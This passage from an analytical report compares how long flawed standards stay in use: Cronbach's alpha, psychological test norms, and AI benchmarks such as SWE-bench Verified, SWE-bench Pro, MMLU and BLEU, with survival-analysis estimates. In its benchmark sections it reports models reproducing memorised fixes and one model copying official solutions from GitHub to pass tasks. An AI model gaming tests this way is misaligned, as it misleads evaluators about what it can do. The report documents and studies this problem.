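| Questions correlate with the trait at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All correlate with the trait at 0.6, but two have similar wording and correlate with each other at 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

In the last row, similar wording raises the scale's alpha above the 0.70 threshold while making the scale less reliable. A high alpha also does not show that a scale measures a single trait. If three questions measure anxiety, three measure an unrelated trait, and questions within each set correlate at 0.8, the alpha for all six is 0.74.

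Melvin Novick and Charles Lewis proved the conditions in 1967, so the flaw has been known since then. Criticism has continued. In a paper published in 2004, after his death, Cronbach wrote that he no longer considered alpha the best way to examine most data. Klaas Sijtsma's *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha* (2009) argued that better estimates existed and that alpha gave little information about what a scale measures. Daniel McNeish's *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We'll Take It From Here* (2018) recommended alternatives, including omega, which estimates how strongly each question reflects the trait instead of assuming they all reflect it equally.

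In their 2019 reply, *Thanks Coefficient Alpha, We Still Need You!*, Tenko Raykov and George Marcoulides argued that alpha is close to the true reliability when questions reflect one trait about equally well and share no other source of error, and that researchers can check whether these conditions hold. Victoria Savalei and Steven Reise pointed out that omega can also mislead because it depends on choosing the right statistical model. Sijtsma partly defended alpha too, arguing in a 2021 paper with Julius Pfadt that an estimate that errs on the low side is useful as a cautious check of quality. The small error in the table's middle row supports that defence. The last row is harder to defend, and Sijtsma and Pfadt address that case by arguing that shared wording falls outside the theory behind alpha.

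None of this has displaced alpha. In 2000 Thomas Hogan and colleagues found that it made up about two thirds of the reliability figures in a large directory of psychological measures. Ian Hussey and colleagues, in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* (2025), called it the most widely reported index of reliability and collected more than 180,000 values from journals and a test database. More of them were exactly 0.70 than chance or good practice could explain. Researchers may drop questions until a scale reaches 0.70, much as companies once reduced rents to keep lease payments under 90% of an asset's value.

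Software helped keep alpha in use. SPSS, a statistics program popular with psychologists, has long offered alpha in a simple menu but added omega only in 2021. No organisation has the authority to withdraw a formula, so alpha has no official retirement date.

### What the profession's own rules require

The American associations for educational research, psychology and measurement in education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which includes rules on outdated tests. The first versions appeared in 1954 and 1955, and revisions followed in 1966, 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014, at intervals of 8 to 15 years. The 2014 edition makes publishers responsible for revising or withdrawing a test when new research or changed conditions undermine it, and for updating its norms while it remains on sale, but it allows a test of any age to stay on the market if it is still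 useful.

Rule 9.08 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, in force since 2003 and similar to a 1992 rule, forbids psychologists from basing decisions on tests that are "obsolete and not useful for the current purpose". Because a test must meet both conditions to be barred, a psychologist who uses an old edition can answer a complaint by arguing that it is still useful for that patient. The code does not set a number of years after which this argument fails.

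Old norms can cause measurable harm. Average IQ performance in the United States rose by about 3 points a decade during the twentieth century, so a test with 15-year-old norms gives scores about 4.5 points too high. Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci (2003) studied school records of children near the cut-off for intellectual disability. Children retested on a newly normed edition lost 5.6 points on average and were more likely to be diagnosed than children retested on the same edition. An old IQ test can also widen the gap between IQ and achievement scores used to diagnose a learning disability.

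Neither the *Standards* nor the ethics code sets a deadline for switching to a new edition, though practitioners often hear that they should switch within a year. In a 2018 position paper led by Shane Bush, several neuropsychological organisations rejected a fixed deadline and told clinicians to decide on the evidence. There can be good reasons to wait. In 2010, David Loring and Russell Bauer warned that new editions of the main intelligence and memory tests had too little data from patients with neurological conditions, while the older versions had decades of research on these patients.

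Figures on how fast practitioners switch are scarce. One example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire from 1943 whose norms came mostly from white visitors to a Minnesota hospital. A revised edition with a national sample came out in 1989, but the publisher kept the original available until 1999. The publisher could end the overlap by withdrawing the original, but nobody has that control over alpha.

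### Courts, legislation and persuasion

| Standard | Flaw date | Decision date | Effective date | Half-use date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-achievement gap, as a federal requirement | 1994 | December 2004 | October 2006 | Not applicable |
| IQ-achievement gap, as a permitted method | 1994 | None at federal level, bans in seven states | Varies by state | Not reached by 2019–20 |
| Race norms in the NFL concussion scheme | 2002 | October 2021 | March 2022 | 2022 |
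| Race norms in ordinary practice | 2002 | None binding, AACN's advice in November 2021 | None | Unknown |
| Cronbach's alpha | 1967 | None | None | Not reached, as far as anyone has measured |

Legislation ended the federal requirement to use the gap after 12 years, and a lawsuit ended race norms in the concussion scheme after 20. But Congress still let states use the gap, so the method has lasted at least 32 years since the flaw date. The court's order did not cover the disability plans or the clinics that use the same norms.

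Persuasion alone has worked less well, and alpha is still in general use after 59 years. Alpha is also the least harmful case, because it is often close to the true reliability. The football players could show a judge how much money the norms had cost them, but nobody can sue over a questionnaire with an alpha of 0.72 and a true reliability of 0.56, even though it may weaken the findings of every study that uses it.

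## How quickly does machine learning abandon a flawed benchmark?

No organisation can withdraw Cronbach's alpha or most of the benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI models. Machine learning might still abandon a flawed measure faster than psychology does, because the models under test improve every few months. Companies that sell models soon have little use for a test that every new model passes, whereas a reliability formula can stay in use indefinitely.

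### How a benchmark becomes a standard

A benchmark usually begins as a research paper with a set of tasks that anyone can download. It becomes a standard when a company reports a score on it at the launch of a prominent model, because rivals then need a score on the same test to show that their models are better. Websites that rank models add the test, and researchers choose it because their readers know the earlier scores. All of this happens without a vote by any committee that could later retire the benchmark.

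San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) that AI companies have little reason to give up a bad test. Wrong answers in the answer key and leaked questions often raise scores, and a company that drops a test can no longer compare its new model with its old ones. Researchers who built the test may also want to protect their work.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a problem and the project's code from before programmers fixed it, then writes its own fix. The fix succeeds if the resulting code passes tests that the model cannot see. Some of these tests come from the programmers' own fix, and others check that nothing else has broken.

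Programmers had written each test in the coding benchmark SWE-bench to check one particular fix, so some tests rejected correct fixes that differed in detail. Some problem reports were also too vague to act on, and some tests failed on the wrong version of Python whatever the model had done. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each, and in August it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Most leading AI developers adopted it within months.

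By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported.

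The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the fix that the task does not mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the task does not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem report, so a model that solves the problem but names its function anything else fails. In another, the original patch fixed three separate problems and the tests check all three, but the task describes only the last.

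The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, which would mean 297 bad tasks. The engineers found 82, or 16.4% of the 500. That is a minimum, since nobody audited the 362 tasks that o3 could solve, but it is already above the research group Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The engineers also could not find tests that are too easy to pass, because they looked only at tasks that o3 tended to fail. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for such tests by paying four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes that the automatic grader had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of these fixes.

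OpenAI's second finding was contamination. The tasks and their solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to probe three others (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for memorized material, with up to 15 turns on each task. Given a few words of a problem report, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a solution from little more than the task's number.

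GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so a second judge checked the worst cases for this. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the test shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Better evidence of an effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. In its written reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled the release notes in which the required setting first appeared.

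On 23 February 2026, eighteen months after publishing the benchmark, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had something to gain, since a contaminated test can inflate rivals' scores. But OpenAI had also published evidence against its own models, and outsiders had already raised the same concern. In June 2025, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, by Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam, showed that models could often name the faulty file from the problem report without seeing the code, but did much worse on projects outside SWE-bench. The flaw date for contamination is therefore June 2025, eight months before OpenAI's decision.

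### Who kept reporting the score

The other developers did not stop using the benchmark at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 80.6% for its V4 model in April 2026, according to ForkLog. Anthropic included the benchmark in its launch of Claude Opus 4.7 that spring, noting that its checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorised and that the new model still beat the old one with those problems excluded. A June comparison by R&D World (2026) lists scores of about 95% for Anthropic's newest models and none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave a score of 96.0% in the text but left it out of the summary table.

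Independent testers were divided too. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still displays results. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, according to its own *SWE-bench Verified* page, last updated on 1 September 2026. The company attributes the decision there to saturation, without mentioning the faulty tests or the leaked answers.

The top score on that page is 97%, so the best model failed 15 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. The best model passed faulty tasks either because it had seen the solutions or because it had become good at guessing what hidden tests require. Either way, the last few points measure something other than the ability to repair software.

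Researchers had changed their habits less than companies had. *TestJack* (October 2026) still calls SWE-bench Verified "the de facto standard" for testing coding agents, eight months after the benchmark's makers gave it up.

### The recommended successor

OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. Its 731 public tasks cover several programming languages and require longer fixes than those in the older benchmark. Scale AI chose projects whose licences restrict commercial reuse, partly to reduce the chance that companies had trained on them. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, added SWE-bench Pro to its public dashboard as developers shifted from SWE-bench Verified, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

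The best models' scores on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too and published the findings in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the tasks and the models' failed attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. AI agents carried out the first, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark's 731). The second used five engineers per task, who judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers also found more than twice as many tasks whose tests accepted incomplete fixes as the first review did. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, at most seven months after making it.

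Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history, according to The Decoder.

Scale AI decided to repair the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every flagged task. When the instructions left out something the tests required, an engineer added it, and a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. When the fault lay in the tests, the team usually discarded the task. It discarded 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391, mostly by correcting the grading files.

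The team also blocked internet access. In an earlier round, one leading model had copied the official solution from the code-sharing site GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

The repaired benchmark was almost saturated at release, as Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of its 642 tasks. In Anthropic's own tests in July, the same model had scored 79.2% on the original version. The settings differed, but most of the 20-point gap probably comes from the repairs, so a reader who compared scores from the two versions would mistake the repairs for a gain in ability. Dan and colleagues reply that a nearly saturated test can still rank weaker and cheaper models, which scored as low as 87.2%. For the strongest models, they offer a separate set of 51 hard tasks, on which Claude Opus 5 already scored 98.0%.

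Other researchers made their own corrected versions. One group revised 102 tasks to make SWE-Bench Pro Verified, and *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed 113 tasks and used the remaining 618. By the autumn of 2026, at least four versions of SWE-bench Pro were in use, and only custom could settle which was official.

### Wrong answers in question sets

The answer keys in question-and-answer benchmarks can be wrong, as can the hidden tests in coding benchmarks. MMLU, released in 2020, contains almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and for several years was the first score listed in most model launches. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample from every subject. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. The errors included wrong answers, questions with several right answers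 and questions that lacked the context needed to understand them.

An error rate of 6.49% matters little when models score 40%, but it matters a great deal when the best models score near 90% and differ by only a point or two. The audit appeared at about the time scores reached that level, so its effect on MMLU's use is hard to separate from the effect of saturation. Gema and colleagues published a corrected set, but developers mostly moved on to harder tests. MMLU has not quite disappeared. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 gives no score for the English original but does give one for GMMLU, a multilingual version, which will still contain any wrong answers the translators did not notice.

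Humanity's Last Exam was a response to this saturation. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked specialists for questions that the models of the time could not answer, and published 2,500 of them in early 2025. This selection method favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The makers reviewed those fields and estimated an error rate of about 18%.

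The exam's makers later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis used in "Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5" (October 2026). Developers continued to report scores on the original in the year after the FutureHouse study. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7% with web search. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model seemed to have looked it up.

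Rechecking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Sang Truong, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues at Stanford developed a method for choosing which to check first. The method, described in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), borrows from the statistics of school examinations. If a benchmark measures one ability, models with high totals should be more likely than models with low totals to get each question right. If the five best models all miss a question and the five worst all get it right, the answer key may be wrong, or the grader may be rejecting a correct answer because of its format. In one case, the key was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars".

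Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged across nine benchmarks. After corrections to one of these benchmarks, GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second place. The method cannot find a fault that affects strong and weak models equally, and it assumes that the benchmark measures a single ability.

Small corrections can change rankings because the differences between models are often small. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

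### Using AI to audit benchmarks

Since 2025, AI models have become good enough to do much of the checking. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the instructions, working environment and grading method for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent looked for faults in each task and had to cite the file containing the evidence. It found a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), followed by coding (14.1%), and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%). In medicine it was 41.5%. When the researchers removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average score rose by 9.9%.

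These rates are rough. To test the agent, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had fixed independently. The agent found 14 of them. It also reported 10 other findings on those tasks, some of which were probably real faults that the maintainers had missed. On two scientific benchmarks, between 41% and 50% of its findings matched experts' lists of faults.

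*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) raises a more basic objection, based on a test of such auditors against faults that benchmark makers have acknowledged. Researchers often count a faulty task as detected whenever the auditor flags it, even if for the wrong reason. That can overstate the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

Automated audits have nevertheless sped up the discovery of faults, which can now become public faster than people can agree on how to respond. OpenAI needed a large team of engineers to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified eighteen months after its release. For SWE-bench Pro, it used AI agents to do a similar audit within about a year of release, and other researchers audited the benchmark at about the same time.

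### Two old standards that survived

BLEU is a formula for scoring machine translation that researchers at IBM published in 2002. It compares a computer's translation with one by a human, and counts how many of the computer's words, and its sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in the human version. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares, the score is:

BLEU = length penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

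The penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short. The formula takes no account of meaning. Suppose that the human translation is "the minister rejected the plan yesterday":

| Computer's translation | Matching words | Matching pairs of words |
|---|---|---|
| The minister approved the plan yesterday | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Yesterday the minister turned down the plan | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 |

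In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed that a higher score on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In one evaluation of translation from Arabic, the system that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers on machine translation from 2010 to 2020. Nearly all of them used BLEU, and about three quarters used nothing else. The share that relied on BLEU alone grew over the decade, while researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they considered better. The survey ends in 2020, so it misses any later move to newer metrics such as COMET, which judges translations with a trained neural network.

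BLEU has lasted for some of the same reasons as Cronbach's alpha. It is free and quick, works in any language, and lets researchers compare their results with twenty years of earlier papers. Its defenders add that it is adequate for comparing two versions of the same system, which is how many researchers use it. Researchers can also apply the formula to new texts every year, so it cannot leak or be used up the way a set of test questions can.

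Researchers kept using the KDD Cup 99 data even after the data had become a poor way to compare methods. The data come from a 1999 competition to detect attacks on computer networks, and describe simulated traffic on an imitation US Air Force network. John McHugh criticised the simulation in 2000 because nobody had shown that it resembled real traffic. In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They also trained 21 simple programs, and all 21 correctly classified the same 86% of the test records, so the test could reveal little about which method was best.

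In 2009, Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues released NSL-KDD, a smaller version of the KDD Cup 99 intrusion-detection data set that removed duplicate records but kept the old simulated traffic. Atilla Özgür and Hamit Erdem found 149 journal articles from 2010 to 2015 that still used the original data. Researchers had few alternatives because real network traffic contains private information that companies seldom release, and reviewers expected a comparison with earlier results.

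### A procedure for retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure that would give benchmarks something like an official end. They list seven reasons to deprecate one, which means telling people to stop using it for current and future models:

| Reason | Meaning | Example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are too close to the maximum to separate models | MMLU, GSM8K |
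| Contamination | Models have memorised the questions | Several known leaks |
| Statistical bias | Uneven data let a model score well by a trick | Always answering "normal" when few cases are abnormal |
| Annotation errors | Too many answers are wrong | The virology part of MMLU |
| Obsolete task | The task no longer matters or is solved | Making words from jumbled letters |
| Invalid assumptions | The test simplifies real use too much | Finding one fact in a long text, when real users need several |
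| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning | Data frozen on the day of collection |

They set no thresholds and expect precedents to build up, as in case law. The procedure has three steps: assessment, report and notification. First, the people responsible for a benchmark regularly check it against these criteria, decide which parts are still valid, and consult its makers and users. They then publish a report with their reasons, a timetable, a replacement if one exists, and advice on how to read past scores. Finally, they announce the decision where they first published the benchmark, mark it clearly in catalogues, and contact important users directly. The report can withdraw all or part of the benchmark. Partial withdrawal suits leaked questions or a few wrong answers, while an obsolete task usually requires full withdrawal.

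People who create benchmarks often lose interest in them or defend them, so the framework would also let governments and industry bodies publish lists of deprecated benchmarks, with a right of appeal. The paper suggests that the European Union's AI Office do this for tests of dangerous abilities.

OpenAI roughly followed the first two steps with SWE-bench Verified. It published its evidence and reasons and recommended a replacement, though the replacement turned out to have similar faults. Notification was weaker, since researchers could still download the dataset in August 2026, and websites that listed scores showed a warning only if their owners had chosen to add one, as Epoch AI did.

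Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, would put this duty on the websites that publish rankings. He argues that no ranking should appear without an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden test requirements, leak checks, and a second score on a cleaner subset. His proposal needs no central authority, but website owners would have to agree to publish evidence against their own rankings.

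### Is machine learning faster?

| Benchmark | Flaw date | Decision date | Effective date | Half-use date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | June 2025 | February 2026, by OpenAI for itself | None | Not measured |
| SWE-bench Pro, first version | 2026 | By September 2026 (OpenAI), October 2026 (Scale AI's new version) | None | Not measured |
| MMLU | 2024 | None | None | Not measured |
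| Humanity's Last Exam | July 2025 | By October 2026, when the refined version was available | None | Not measured |
| BLEU | 2006 | None | None | Not reached by 2020 |
| KDD Cup 99 data | 2009 | None | None | Not measured |

Machine learning can be very fast when judged by the time from flaw to decision. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified eight months after the first published evidence of contamination, whereas American kidney specialists took two years to drop the race term and the Basel Committee took 17 to drop value-at-risk. But OpenAI's decision bound only OpenAI. None of the six benchmarks has an effective date, so all six, including two that are 17 and 20 years past their flaw dates, are censored cases under the definitions used for the other professions.

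Saturation seems to do more than audits to end a benchmark's use. Vals AI dropped SWE-bench Verified because models had stopped failing it, and the Center for AI Safety moved to SWE-bench Pro for much the same reason. Anthropic kept publishing SWE-bench Verified scores after the audit and moved them out of its summary table only once they reached 96%. A company launching a model needs a test that its last model did badly on, and a test with wrong answers can meet that need for a while.

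This pressure is weaker in academic research, where authors need scores they can compare with those in earlier papers. It also doesn't affect formulas, which is why translation researchers could replace their test texts every year and still score them with BLEU. Machine learning therefore quickly replaces the question sets that companies use to sell models, but replaces its formulas about as slowly as psychology does.

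A profession that changes tests every year has little time to check each new one. Developers adopted SWE-bench Pro before they found its broken tasks, whereas an accounting board spends years collecting comments on a draft standard before anyone has to use it.

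## What is the typical time to retirement once standards still in use are counted?

An average of completed retirements would leave out the standards that last longest, because they are still in use. It would exclude Cronbach's alpha, in use after 59 years, and all of machine learning, where nobody has formally retired any of the six benchmarks.

### Eighteen standards on one scale

Each figure in the table below is the year a replacement or ban first became binding on anyone, minus the year the flaw became known. A plus sign means the standard is still in use, so the figure is a minimum.

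| Standard | Flaw date | Decision date | Effective date | Half-use date | Status in December 2026 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilogram prototype | 1991 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | Retired | 28 |
| Race term in kidney equations | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 | Retired | 3 |
| MDRD kidney equation | 2009 | 2021 | 2022 | Probably by 2023 | Retired | 13 |
| Cockcroft-Gault formula for drug doses | About 2006 | None | None | Not measured | In use | 20+ |
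| Pulse oximeters | 1990 | None known | None known | Not measured | In use | 36+ |
| Operating leases off the balance sheet (US) | 1996 | 2016 | 2019 | 2019 | Retired | 23 |
| Loan losses recorded once incurred (US) | 2009 | 2016 | 2020 | Probably 2020 | Retired | 11 |
| Value-at-risk for bank capital | 1999 | 2016 | 2024 | Not reached | Retired in Canada and Japan | 25 |
| LIBOR | 2008 | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 to 2023 | Retired | 13 |
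| IQ-achievement gap | 1994 | 2004 | 2006 | Not reached by 2019–20 | No longer required, still widely permitted | 12 |
| Race norms in brain tests | 2002 | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 in the NFL scheme, unknown elsewhere | Retired in the NFL scheme | 20 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 1967 | None | None | Not reached | In use | 59+ |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | 2026, by OpenAI for itself | None | Not measured | In use | 1+ |
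| SWE-bench Pro, first version | 2026 | 2026, by OpenAI and Scale AI | None | Not measured | In use | 0+ |
| MMLU | 2024 | None | None | Not measured | In use | 2+ |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | By 2026 | None | Not measured | In use | 1+ |
| BLEU | 2006 | None | None | Not reached by 2020 | In use | 20+ |
| KDD Cup 99 data | 2009 | None | None | Not measured | In use | 17+ |

This count leaves out the four-hour antibiotic target for pneumonia because it has no firm dates, the cancer screening practices because they are misuses of sound tests, and Medicare's heart-failure measures because Medicare corrected them without withdrawing them.

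### Why the retired cases mislead

Nine of the eighteen standards have an effective date. Their times are 3, 11, 12, 13, 13, 20, 23, 25 and 28 years, with a median of 13 and a mean of 16.4. These figures understate the typical time because they leave out the standards still in use, which tend to be the slowest to retire.

Medical publishing has the same problem on a larger scale. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, followed 8,477 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence and encourages its authors to keep their reviews current. Among reviews updated at least once, the median interval between updates was 57.2 months. But 64.3% had never been updated, so the median describes only about a third of the reviews. Some of those never updated were too recent to need it, or covered questions with no new trials.

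Counting every standard still in use as retired in December 2026 gives a median of 15 years for the eighteen standards. That is still too short, because standards such as alpha, which is counted at 59 years, will stay in use after that date.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for this situation. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. If a patient was alive after four years, the method uses the fact that they survived at least that long, without guessing when they will die.

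The usual technique, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, goes through the retirements in order of how long each standard lasted. At each retirement, it counts the standards "at risk", meaning those that had lasted and been observed for at least that long. It then calculates the share of these that were not retired at that point and multiplies it by the shares from all earlier retirements. A censored case counts as at risk until its observation ends, and never counts as a retirement.

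Of the eighteen standards, four recent benchmarks drop out within two years, before the first retirement. That leaves 14 at risk when the race term goes at year 3:

| Years since flaw date | At risk | Retired | Share surviving this stop | Share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 92.9% |
| 11 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 85.7% |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 78.6% |
| 13 | 11 | 2 | 9/11 | 64.3% |
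| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 56.3% |
| 23 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 45.0% |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 33.8% |
| 28 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 22.5% |

The number at risk falls from 11 to 8 between years 13 and 20 because two standards retire and observation of the KDD data ends at year 17. Cockcroft-Gault and BLEU both reach 20 years in 2026, and by convention they still count as at risk at year 20 and leave the count just afterwards.

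The median time to retirement is 23 years, the first point at which the estimated share of standards not yet retired falls to half or less. That is ten years longer than the median for retired standards alone. The estimated share stops falling at 22.5% because the two standards that remain after year 28, pulse oximeters and alpha, have no end date.

The median of 23 years counts value-at-risk, the IQ gap and race norms as retired, although each has been only partly retired. If these three are counted as still in use, after 27, 32 and 24 years respectively, only six retirements remain and the median rises to 28 years.

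### A constant rate of retirement

A simpler calculation needs no table. It assumes that the hazard rate, the chance per year that a profession retires a standard still in use, never changes. The rate is then the number of retirements divided by the total years of exposure, which is the sum of the time that every standard, retired or not, spent in use after its flaw date. With 8 retirements in 120 years of exposure:

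rate = 8 ÷ 120 = 0.067 a year

median = ln 2 ÷ rate = 0.693 ÷ 0.067 = 10.4 years

The natural logarithm of 2 appears because, at a constant retirement rate, the share of standards still in use shrinks exponentially, and the median time to retirement is when that share reaches one half.

The nine retired standards in the comparison had 148 years of exposure and the nine still in use have had 156, for a total of 304. The retirement rate is 9 ÷ 304 = 0.030, or about 3% a year, and the median time to retirement is 23.4 years. With only nine retirements, the uncertainty from chance alone is wide, and the 95% interval for the median runs from about 12 to 51 years.

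The constant-rate and Kaplan-Meier methods agree on the median partly by luck, because the retirement rate was not constant. In the first ten years after each flaw date, there was one retirement in 137 years of exposure. Between the tenth and thirtieth years there were eight in 132, about eight times the rate. At a constant 3% a year, 26% of flawed standards would be retired within ten years, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate is only 7%. The constant-rate median is also sensitive to one very old case, alpha, which accounts for 59 of the 304 years of exposure. Without alpha, that median falls to 19 years, while the Kaplan-Meier median stays at 23.

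A much larger data set shows that the methods can give very different medians. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issued during the pandemic. It recorded 616,293 days of exposure and a rate of 0.0015463 updates or withdrawals a day. A constant rate would imply a median life of 448 days, but the Kaplan-Meier median was 739 days. Many recommendations survived for about two years and then ended close together. The surviving share fell from a half to a quarter in only six weeks, between days 739 and 781.

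### Where the time goes

The nine retired standards spent 148 years in use after their flaws became known. Of these, 123 years (83%) passed before the responsible body made a decision and 25 between the decision and the effective date. The averages differ by profession:

| Profession | Retired standards | Average years from flaw to decision | Average years from decision to effective date | From effective date to half use |
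|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrology | 1 | 27 | 1 | 2 years |
| Medicine | 2 | 7 | 1 | About a year or less |
| Accounting | 2 | 13.5 | 3.5 | Almost none |
| Bank regulation | 2 | 13 | 6 | 1 to 2 years for LIBOR, not reached for value-at-risk |
| Psychological testing | 2 | 14.5 | 1.5 | Almost none in the NFL scheme, at least 13 years for the IQ gap |
| Machine learning | 0 | Under a year for OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified | No effective date | Not measured |

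The wait for a decision was the longest stage in all five professions that have retired a standard. These averages understate that wait, because nobody has yet made a decision about Cockcroft-Gault, alpha, BLEU or the KDD data. The Kaplan-Meier median time to a decision is 19 years, compared with 12 for the retired cases alone. Decisions then take a median of two years to come into effect.

Bank regulation has the longest second stage. It would be even longer if value-at-risk's were measured up to when its replacement takes effect in the EU and Britain, eleven or twelve years after the Basel Committee's decision. Accounting boards also give long notice, but their dates are binding, so there is almost no third stage.

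In medicine, how quickly a flawed standard is retired depends on whether anyone can order the change. Binding rules followed the kidney recommendation within a year, whereas smear tests on women over 65 took thirteen years to fall by half after the expert panel's advice. Machine learning has so far resembled the smear test case, because nobody can order a change.

The second stage can be very short if an organisation prepares for it. McFarlane and colleagues found that NICE published its pandemic updates an average of 29 days after deciding on them. Its staff searched for new evidence every week and had a standing panel of experts. But most of these updates changed advice on running health services, which NICE could publish on its own website, whereas a new bank capital rule needs legislation and new software.

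### What published survival studies add

Medical researchers have used survival analysis to study how long published advice remains sound. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) took 100 reviews of drug, device and procedure trials and looked for later evidence that would have changed their conclusions, such as a result gaining or losing statistical significance, or new information about harm. The median time until such evidence appeared was 5.5 years (95% interval 4.6 to 7.6). Seven reviews were already out of date when published.

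A constant rate of going out of date fits the reviews well. A median of 5.5 years implies that 12% would be out of date after one year and 22% after two, and the study found 15% and 23%. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that the median life of a review may be just under three years in fields where researchers publish very quickly.

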